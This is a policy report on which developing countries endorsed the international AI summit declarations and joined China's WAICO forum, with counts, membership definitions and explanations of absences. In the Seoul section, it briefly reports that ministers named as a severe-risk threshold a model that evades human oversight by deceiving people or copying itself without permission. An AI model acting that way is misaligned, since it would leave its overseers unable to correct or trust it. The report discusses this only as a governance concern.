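# Developing countries at the international AI summits and in China's AI forums

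## The two sets of meetings and what a signature means

Since 2023 governments have discussed artificial intelligence at two sets of international meetings. The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. China holds the other set in Shanghai, where the yearly World AI Conference (WAIC) has in recent years been held alongside a high-level meeting on global AI governance. In July 2026 the Shanghai meetings led to a permanent body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which states join by treaty.

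Developing countries take part in both sets of meetings, and the hosts cite the number of countries involved as a sign of support. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), British ministers described the Bletchley Declaration as signed by 28 governments representing a majority of the world's population and economy. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said in November 2026 that the international community had responded actively to WAICO and that 38 countries had become founding members, according to the state news agency Xinhua (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Totals like these cover very different acts, from sending a delegation to ratifying a treaty, which is a much bigger step. A government missing from a list may never have been invited.

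### Chronology

The United Kingdom started the summit series and co-hosted the Seoul meeting with South Korea. France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, and India hosted the next one, so the label "Western-led" fits the early summits best.

| Date | Meeting and place | Host | Outcome document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
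| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, Seoul | South Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| 4–6 July 2024 | WAIC, Shanghai | China | Shanghai Declaration |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI |
| 26–28 July 2025 | WAIC, Shanghai | China | Global AI Governance Action Plan |
| 18–19 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
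| 17–20 July 2026 | WAIC, Shanghai | China | Two action plans, on AI cooperation and on AI ethics; WAICO agreement (16 July) |

Some of these dates simplify what happened. Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), on the Indian government's site, gives 18–19 February for the New Delhi summit, but the programme filled the week and the declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February. Ministers signed the WAICO agreement the day before WAIC 2026 opened, though the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) lists the signing as a major outcome of the conference.

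WAIC is also a trade fair. It drew more than 400,000 visitors in 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). City News Service's *WAIC 2025 opens in Shanghai with global calls for AI governance* (2025) reported that company executives and Nobel laureates attended the previous year's event alongside Premier Li Qiang and foreign officials. A delegation may therefore have come to Shanghai mainly for business. The same applies to the New Delhi summit, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments.

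### Which countries belong to the Global South

"Global South" is a loose name for the developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. There is no official list, and writers draw the boundary in different places, so two people can count the Global South signatories of the same declaration and reach different totals. Membership of the Group of 77 (G77), the developing countries' negotiating bloc at the United Nations, is a firmer basis for counting, because countries chose to join and the bloc was formed decades before these meetings. Seventy-seven countries founded it on 15 June 1964. The G77 now says it has 134 members and aims to promote their collective economic interests and strengthen their joint negotiating position within the UN. In this report's counts, a developing country is any G77 member other than China.

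China needs to be counted separately for two reasons. The G77 includes China in its 134 members, and Beijing has supported the bloc politically and paid into it since 1994, but the Chinese government does not consider itself a member. The bloc therefore issues its statements as "the Group of 77 and China". More importantly, China hosts one of the two sets of meetings and proposed WAICO, so it should not be included in a count of developing countries that accepted its offer. Excluding China leaves 133, one of which, Palestine, is a UN observer and not a member state.

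A few countries sit awkwardly with this rule:

- **Türkiye** is on the Bletchley list and often passes for an emerging economy, but it belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, and not to the G77. It falls outside the count.
- **Mexico** helped found the G77 and left after joining the OECD in 1994. The group approved its return in 2023, but the official membership list still omits it. A count from that list leaves Mexico out, and including it would add one to the total wherever it appears.
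- **Kazakhstan** and **Serbia** both joined WAICO, and neither is in the G77. Yugoslavia was a founding member, but Serbia did not inherit the seat. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, also in WAICO, are outside the bloc as well.
- **Singapore**, the **United Arab Emirates** and **Saudi Arabia** are G77 members and count, despite their high incomes.

These cases can change a small total considerably. The Bletchley list includes eleven G77 members besides China, and three of them, Singapore, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, are richer per head than Türkiye. The rule is a better measure of diplomatic alignment with the developing countries' bloc than of poverty or technical capacity.

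### What each form of participation costs a government

Attendance is the lowest level of commitment, since a government pays for a delegation but agrees to nothing. About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the endorsers at 86 countries and two international organisations in Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Roughly thirty countries therefore attended but had not endorsed the text when the summit closed. The gap in Shanghai was probably wider. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations came to WAIC 2026, and 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement, but the combined figure of 102 does not show how many countries attended.

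A country may also appear on a host's list of those present, which can mean attendance or something more. The best example is the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which ends with a list of names under the words "The countries represented were" and no mention there of signing. Newspapers and officials nevertheless called these countries signatories. The UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a press release from the summit's opening day, variously describes the same countries as "endorsing" the declaration, as attendees who have signed it and, at the end, as "countries represented". The Australian Government also says that Australia signed.

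The country names on the Bletchley declaration are best read as endorsements, whatever the heading above them. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees dated the day before the meeting, includes New Zealand but not Chile. The declaration includes Chile, but New Zealand appears only in a later note, which records that it joined the commitment on 23 October 2024. Chile may have confirmed late. New Zealand's absence is stronger evidence, because if the declaration had only recorded who attended, New Zealand would have been on it from the start and would have had nothing to join a year later.

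An endorsement is a government's agreement to put its name to a political declaration. It creates no legal duty and needs no vote in parliament, and a new government can drop it without breaking any law. The risk is political, because other states and domestic critics can quote the text back to the government, and the size of that risk depends on the wording. Both the United States and China endorsed the nonbinding New Delhi Declaration, which suggests that endorsing it required little of either country.

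Signing a treaty carries more legal weight. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement for China at the ceremony of 16 July 2026, and that representatives of other countries attended without signing. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to carry out its terms. But the state does have a limited duty under the general law of treaties not to act so as to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not become a party. China counts every state that signed as a founding member of WAICO, so the term "founding member" shows only that a state signed.

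Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by an agreement, and in many countries the decision does not rest with the foreign ministry. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted to ratify the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, nearly four months after Wang signed it. Three days later Guo presented China as the first country to ratify. Since even China, which proposed the organization and houses its headquarters, took that long, the lack of ratification by another signatory is so far weak evidence that it is reconsidering.

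Money and staff are the most convincing evidence of commitment, because a government must take them from some other use. WAICO is too new to have much of a record of receiving either. In August 2026 it was still settling its leadership, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The founding agreement provides for a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, so contributions of both kinds should become visible in time. The summits have no such body, but governments have contributed people to their work. After Bletchley, the UK commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries. A government could therefore lend an expert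 to the summit process without signing a treaty, so countries do not all move from lighter commitments to heavier ones in the same order.

### Why a country may be missing from a list

The published lists do not show why a country is absent. It may have refused, the host may not have invited it, or it may not yet have got round to joining.

The UK's invitation policy explains most of the absences from Bletchley. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) described a meeting of "a small number of countries", along with academics, companies and civil society groups, "who have already done thinking in this area". In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Paul Scully (2023) put the limit at around 100 participants and said the government had considered national security in choosing them. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported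 that Matt Clifford, who led the preparations, attributed the limit partly to the small size of the historic site.

The same article reports that by early September only six of the European Union's 27 member states had been invited: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Those six are the only EU members on the Bletchley list, so the final list closely followed the invitations. The absence of Sweden and Poland does not show that they opposed AI safety, and neither does the absence of Ghana and Peru.

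China was admitted on different grounds. In a speech that MR Online quotes, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that no serious AI strategy could leave out the world's leading AI powers. Clifford, in an article that PoliticsHome cites, wanted a conversation that included "some countries with whom we have profound differences". A country's strength in AI could outweigh political distrust, but few developing countries had that strength.

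Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries at Bletchley, Brazil and Chile were the only South American ones, and Central America had no delegates, according to ESG Investor's *Inclusivity key to minimising AI's social harms*. Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote in the week of the summit that representation had never been one of its goals. He also objected to the agenda, arguing that misuse and loss of control meant little to people already living with AI's harms, such as residents of Santiago fighting a Google data centre in a drought area, or Kenyan workers labelling training data for less than two dollars an hour. Chile and Kenya both attended, so these examples support his criticism of the agenda more than his criticism of attendance. His better evidence on attendance is that twenty Latin American and Caribbean countries had signed an agreement the week before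 the summit to seek a common voice in AI governance, so indifference cannot explain why most of them were absent.

Bletchley still included a wider range of countries than earlier international talks on AI. Many of those talks took place in the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes these forums as excluding the Global South. GovAI noted before the summit that the reported invitees included some developing countries far from the technological frontier.

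It remains unclear which other countries the UK approached. UKTN expected South Africa to take part, but South Africa is on neither the attendance list nor the declaration. It may have declined, dropped out or never had a firm invitation. In November 2023, a member of Parliament asked the government to publish the invitation and attendance lists. In *AI Safety Summit*, the minister Saqib Bhatti (2023) replied with a link to only the attendance list.

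The record of who was invited to Seoul is weaker still. Bhatti (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, told the House of Commons that the meeting built on the legacy of Bletchley, but there seems to be no public statement of who qualified for an invitation. *Second global AI safety summit faces tough questions, lower turnout*, a press analysis published shortly before the meeting, reported that a number of key Bletchley attendees had declined to come. Attendees at these summits include companies and individuals, so the report does not show that any developing country declined.

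Of the explanations for a missing signature, delay is the easiest to confirm, because late signatures are dated. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the declaration within three days of the first count. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July 2026, fifteen days after the ceremony, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, Iran and Sudan sent their ambassadors in China, and Vietnam sent its chargé d'affaires. Vietnam's absence on 16 July was therefore a delay rather than a rebuff to Beijing.

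A country's absence therefore means more when it was free to join. According to SESEC, any state may join WAICO, and India kept accepting signatories after its summit ended. A developing country still missing from either list months later has at least passed up a chance to join, though perhaps only because a ministry was slow. Most developing countries had no such chance at Bletchley.

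## Developing countries on the summit declarations

The four summits produced five main political texts, since Seoul had one for leaders and another for ministers. The number of developing countries on each text ranges from one to 41. The counts below leave out the European Union and other organisations, and the Bletchley row leaves out New Zealand, which joined a year later.

| Text | Countries | Developing countries | China | United States | United Kingdom |
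|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 10 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | 58 or 61 | 16 or 17 | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 | 41 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley

At Bletchley the governments concentrated on "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some specialised systems that could do comparable harm. In the declaration, they warned that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies at home, allowing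 for different national circumstances and laws.

The eleven developing countries on the list are Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. China is also on it. In practice, endorsing the declaration committed most of them to little. Its firmest language concerns the developers of frontier systems, who have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety testing. In 2023 most of those developers were American, British or Chinese, so countries such as Rwanda and the Philippines could endorse that language without having to regulate anyone.

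The declaration also offered them little. The governments welcomed policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building", meaning the development of the skills, computing power, data and institutions needed to use and govern AI. They committed no money and set no deadline.

### Seoul

The Seoul summit held separate sessions for leaders and ministers. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration on 21 May 2024, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). An annex, the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), lists the ten as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Singapore is the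 only G77 member among them.

The ministers' text of the following day lists 27 countries and the EU. Its ten developing countries are the eleven from the Bletchley declaration minus Brazil. China and Ireland are also absent this time, while Mexico and New Zealand appear for the first time.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) covers frontier risk in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included a model that gives real help to non-state groups trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

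The ministers also gave "inclusivity" its own section of the statement, as they did safety and innovation. They recognised a need for joint research and talent development with developing countries, and for safety tests that account for different cultures and languages.

*Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the main participants in the ministers' sessions. *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), from the regulatory news service MLex, reported that China was present but not part of the agreements. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote that Chinese representatives signed a ministerial statement, but this looks like a mistake, because the statement's first paragraph lists its participants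 and China is not among them.

Beijing does not seem to have explained its decision in public. The organisers had invited China only to the ministerial meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. That alone is a weak explanation, since China had accepted the same arrangement at Bletchley and endorsed the declaration there. The content may have mattered more. The ministers planned to share testing methods through their AI safety institutes or similar bodies, and China announced its own counterpart only around the time of the Paris summit, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, also by CSIS.

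Brazil's reasons for not joining the Seoul statement are equally unclear, and it may not have attended the summit. The Japanese ministry does not name Brazil as a main participant, but it also leaves out Chile, Indonesia and Kenya, which all joined the statement. Brazil was back on the Paris list nine months later.

### Paris

The French hosts of the AI Action Summit (2025) shifted the focus away from frontier risk, which is almost absent from the summit's statement. The first priority in the statement, as Canada's prime minister published it, is wider access to AI to reduce digital divides. Other priorities include avoiding market concentration, protecting jobs and making AI environmentally sustainable. The signatories commend the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", but the statement does not include the thresholds that ministers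 had hoped to have ready for Paris.

For developing countries, the Paris text was more concrete than Bletchley's. It announced a platform and incubator for "public interest AI" to support shared data, computing power, technical assistance and training. Five of the platform's nine founding members are developing countries: Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The signatories also acknowledged the African Union's AI strategy and reaffirmed their commitment to start a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI under the United Nations.

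Paragraph 6 of the Paris statement lists coming "AI milestones" that the signatories looked forward to, including the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand and the AI for Good summit. Australia, Canada, France and Japan all endorsed this text. Sending a minister to Shanghai that July is therefore poor evidence that a developing country had taken China's side.

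China's signature surprised some observers. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, credited the co-hosts, France and India, with securing it. The Paris declaration was probably easier for Beijing to accept than the Seoul statement because it gave the UN a large role, mentioned China's own conference and included no request for cooperation on testing.

### The American and British refusals

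Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the United States gave no immediate reason for not signing the Paris statement. But in his speech to the summit, Vice President JD Vance had warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry and said that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". According to CSIS, the Americans also reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

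*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London security think tank RUSI, cites a report in The Times that the United States had demanded a statement with no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published statement refers to the UN several times and has a passage on AI's energy use, so the hosts met only the demand about existential risk.

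Twycross (2025), a minister writing to a member of the House of Lords, explained that the British government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Downing Street denied following the Trump administration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The UK did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

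Four other countries from the Bletchley list are also missing: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The RUSI commentary says, without naming them, that "multiple other countries" from the Bletchley process refused to sign. These four fit the description, but none seems to have publicly explained why it did not sign. The Philippines and Saudi Arabia are developing countries by the G77 rule. Both endorsed the texts before and after Paris, so they are unlikely to have a lasting objection to the summit series.

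### How many countries signed in Paris

The published lists of Paris signatories differ on nine countries, five of them developing. Canada's list has 58 countries and a copy published in Iceland has 61. Only Canada's list includes South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the Vatican, and only the Icelandic copy includes Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Moldova.

The Élysée, the French president's office, published at least two versions of the declaration, both dated 11 February, the summit's last day. The English version, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 58 numbered entries for countries but names only 57, because it lists Estonia twice. It omits Cambodia. International organisations such as UNESCO and private ones such as the AI company Hugging Face are also listed. The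 French version, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), includes Cambodia, lists Estonia once and names only two organisations, the EU and the African Union Commission. Its 58 countries are the same as those on Canada's list.

Press totals vary for similar reasons. The BBC reported 60 countries, which matches the French list if both organisations count as countries. The Algerian broadcaster AL24 News attributed the figure of 61 to the Élysée in *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025). The day before, the Élysée had told Reuters that more countries might sign in the hours after the event.

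Late signatures therefore probably explain the six extra names on the Icelandic copy, which would make it the more recent list, but they cannot explain the three missing names. The Élysée may have listed those governments too early, they may have withdrawn, or the Icelandic copy may be wrong. An article by the UAE's state news agency WAM, *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025), offers a small hint about the UAE. WAM named China, France and India as signatories, but not the UAE. A state agency would normally mention its own government's signature, though one short article is weak evidence. The Élysée does not appear to have published a final list that settles the question.

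Fourteen developing countries are on both lists and can be treated as certain: Brazil, Cambodia, Chile, Djibouti, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Singapore, Thailand and Uruguay. South Africa, the UAE, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire and Egypt are doubtful. The African Union Commission's signature does not resolve the three African cases, because an endorsement by the union's executive body does not put its member states on the list.

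### New Delhi

India's foreign ministry publishes the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) with 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. That is four countries more than when the summit closed. The 41 developing countries among them are:

- **Africa (12):** Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania.
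- **Asia, the Middle East and the Pacific (17):** Bangladesh, Bhutan, Cambodia, Fiji, India, Indonesia, Iran, Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal, Oman, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Tajikistan and the UAE.
- **Latin America and the Caribbean (12):** Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Guyana, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname and Trinidad and Tobago.

At least 26 of these countries had not appeared on any earlier summit text. India's location clearly helped, since five of its South Asian neighbours joined for the first time. Even so, the 41 countries make up less than a third of the G77's members other than China, and most developing countries have never endorsed any text from the summit series.

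Some of the absences from the New Delhi declaration are surprising. Nigeria and Türkiye are the only countries that endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not this one. Nigeria is the clearest case of a developing country dropping out, because it had joined the declarations at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris and helped found the public interest platform, although it may yet sign. Thailand, Uruguay and Djibouti endorsed the Paris statement but not the New Delhi declaration. South Africa, Malaysia and Pakistan are also missing. Poor relations with India may explain Pakistan's absence, but not that of South Africa or Malaysia.

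The declaration is cautious and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The governments "take note of" a charter on spreading access to AI resources, a collection of AI applications that other countries can copy, a network of scientific institutions and a set of principles on retraining workers. A government can take note of something without supporting it or paying for it. Iran and Israel both endorsed the declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine. They probably would not all have endorsed a more demanding text.

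This caution also helps to explain the American return. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the United Nations, human rights or existential risk, and it treats the environment mainly as a matter of energy efficiency, so it leaves out most of what Washington reportedly disliked in the Paris statement. The British return is harder to reconcile with the reasons the government gave in 2025. The New Delhi declaration is vaguer than the Paris statement on global governance, and on security it does little more than note that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. If those had been the UK's decisive objections, it should have stayed out again. Keeping in step with Washington, or good relations with India, may have mattered more to the government.

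China also endorsed the declaration, though few Chinese people reportedly took part in the summit, which fell in the week of the Lunar New Year.

### From frontier risk to access

The summit declarations shifted their focus from risk to access to AI. The word "risk" occurs more than fifteen times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris statement and not at all in the New Delhi one. Access takes up part of one paragraph in the Bletchley Declaration, is the first priority in the Paris statement and takes up most of the New Delhi text.

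The hosts' aims explain this change better than the growing number of developing countries taking part. According to CSIS, France wanted a large and optimistic summit that would attract investment, and accepted that consensus would be harder among more than 100 countries than among thirty. India then built its summit around development. The lists only weakly support the idea that developing countries brought the change about. Ten of them accepted the Seoul ministers' language on severe risks, the most detailed in the series. Developing countries also made up a smaller share of the Paris list than of the Bletchley one, 28 per cent compared with 39 per cent, because all 27 EU members signed in Paris.

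CSIS's comparison exaggerates the growth in signatories across the summits. It lists 29 at Bletchley, 11 in Seoul and 61 in Paris, but the Seoul figure covers only the leaders' declaration. The Seoul ministerial statement had 28 signatories, including the EU, so participation held steady before it more than doubled in Paris.

Safety has since returned as the subject of a much smaller agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised to have AI models tested externally "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. Neither the United States nor China signed. Since France and Canada are two of the six countries, at most four developing countries signed.

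## Developing countries in China's AI forums

China's AI forums have produced policy texts, attendance reports and, since July 2026, a list of states that signed a treaty. The texts and reports can make a developing country look like a supporter even if its government has agreed to nothing.

### Texts without signatories

Between October 2023 and July 2026, China and its yearly conference published six main texts on AI governance. None appears to list countries that agreed to it.

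Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, the Chinese government asked states to respect each other's sovereignty when supplying AI, objected to exclusive groups and technological monopolies, and called for developing countries to have a larger say. It also supported talks within the UN framework about an international institution to govern AI. SESEC sees the Initiative as groundwork for WAICO, but WAICO, which China later founded, operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

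The Shanghai Declaration followed at WAIC in July 2024. It called for joint research, stronger safety and data protection, public education about AI, and a governance system with the UN as its main channel and more representation for developing countries. Most governments could have accepted these proposals, but the declaration does not record any government's acceptance or say which governments, if any, its "we" represents.

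The third text is the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in the name of that year's conference. It describes AI as an international public good and covers infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards, safety and capacity building. In a column for Xinhua, *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, Liang counted six principles and 13 actions in the plan and said that it reflected "broad international consensus", but the plan has no signatories and so is not evidence of such a consensus.

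Both action plans of WAIC 2026 came from Chinese government departments. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued the plan on cooperation jointly with other departments. According to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026), that plan contains eight initiatives, on subjects including data, computing power, talent and rules. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that the plan encourages countries to build open-source communities together and calls for more help with capacity building in developing countries. The plan mostly concerns China's own dealings with other countries.

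The other plan, on AI ethics, makes more requests of foreign governments. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), it calls on countries to apply ethical rules throughout an AI system's life and match controls to risk, in light of their national conditions. China's industry ministry guided the plan's release with unnamed "relevant parties". The ministry says it will work with international organisations to carry out the plan, so foreign support may come later.

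A fifteen-point Chair's Statement also came out during WAIC 2026. A chair usually issues such a statement on its own authority, so delegations do not have to agree on the text. The version in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* has no signatories. It discusses dangerous AI at greater length than the New Delhi declaration does. The chair wanted leading AI companies to develop their models "with prudence", warned of threats to power, finance and transport systems, and asked for clear limits on what AI agents may do. The texts of 2026 therefore do not fit very well with the common contrast between a Western interest in safety and a Chinese interest in development.

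The Chair's Statement is also milder than Xi's speech at the same conference. Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, probably a criticism of American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. The statement leaves this out, perhaps because Beijing wanted a text that its guests would not feel obliged to disown.

None of these documents is evidence that a developing country supports China's position. The UN General Assembly's records are better evidence of countries' views on the subject. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building without a vote, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it. Governments choose whether to co-sponsor a resolution, so the wish for help with AI is clearly widespread. But because the United States also supported the resolution, co-sponsoring it does not show that a developing country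 prefers China to the West.

### Attendance in Shanghai and New York

Shanghai reported that 102 countries and international organisations had official representatives at WAIC 2026. The Chair's Statement gives a similar total, "more than 100", but that total covers officials, business leaders, scholars and researchers, so it could include a country represented only by a scholar. Neither source gives the number of developing countries among the 102.

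In July 2025 Reuters reported that China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, had addressed a round table at WAIC with representatives of more than 30 countries, including South Africa, Qatar, Russia, South Korea and Germany. That figure covers only one meeting within the conference, so comparing it with the later figure of 102 overstates the growth. Government attendance probably did grow, however. Premier Li Qiang opened the previous two conferences, but Xi opened the 2026 one, and a president can attract more senior guests.

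Three foreign leaders spoke at the opening in 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026): Kazakh President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, Cambodian Prime Minister Hun Manet and Thai Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul. Cambodia and Thailand are developing countries by the G77 rule. Cambodia signed the WAICO agreement that week, but Thailand is not among the 37 members that SESEC lists, so a junior delegation's attendance is very weak evidence that its country will join.

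Ministers also made their own demands at the conference. Minette Libom Li Likeng, Cameroon's minister of posts and telecommunications, said that global governance must not marginalise developing countries and called for a "genuinely multilateral approach", according to Fudan University. Her demands fit China's message, but a minister could also make them at a summit in New Delhi or Geneva.

China has a second forum at the UN in New York, the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which it leads with Zambia. At the UN, a "group of friends" is an informal circle of countries that promote a subject together, with no treaty or legal duties. According to Chinese reports, more than 80 countries sent representatives to the first meeting in December 2024. There seems to be no published membership list, so it is unclear how many of them joined. Zambia went further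 and signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026.

### How WAICO was founded

Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at WAIC on 26 July 2025. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, Ma said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join. Foreign newspapers disagreed about the motive. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* cites Japan's Asahi Shimbun, which saw China as eager to assert itself in setting international AI rules, and Spain's La República, which stressed the help for developing countries.

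Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. By June 2026 China was stepping up preparations and inviting all parties to take part, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, less than a year after Li's speech.

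According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Laos and Pakistan sent their deputy prime ministers, who are also their foreign ministers, to sign, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs.

Eight more countries signed at the end of July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Dominica's ambassador signed on 30 July, and that the ambassadors of Georgia and Tanzania and the representatives of five other countries signed on 31 July.

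### The members

SESEC lists the 37 countries that had signed by the end of July. The table below follows that list, except that it puts Russia under Europe instead of Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
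| Asia and the Middle East (15) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe (4) | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

The list agrees with AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), which counted ten African and twelve Asian countries among the first signatories.

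Twenty-nine of WAICO's 37 members are developing countries. The other eight are China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. All thirteen African members and all five from Latin America and the Caribbean belong to the G77, but fewer than a quarter of the G77's members other than China have joined WAICO. Forty-one developing countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, though that was a much smaller step than joining WAICO.

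The foreign ministry counted 38 founding members in November, one more than SESEC did. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not name the extra country, which presumably signed between August and early November. Developing countries therefore make up 29 or 30 of the founding members.

SESEC also cites an estimate by a Chinese science exchange body that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's population and territory. On current figures their share of the population is lower, at about 40 per cent, and more than two fifths of those people live in China.

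### Ratification and structure

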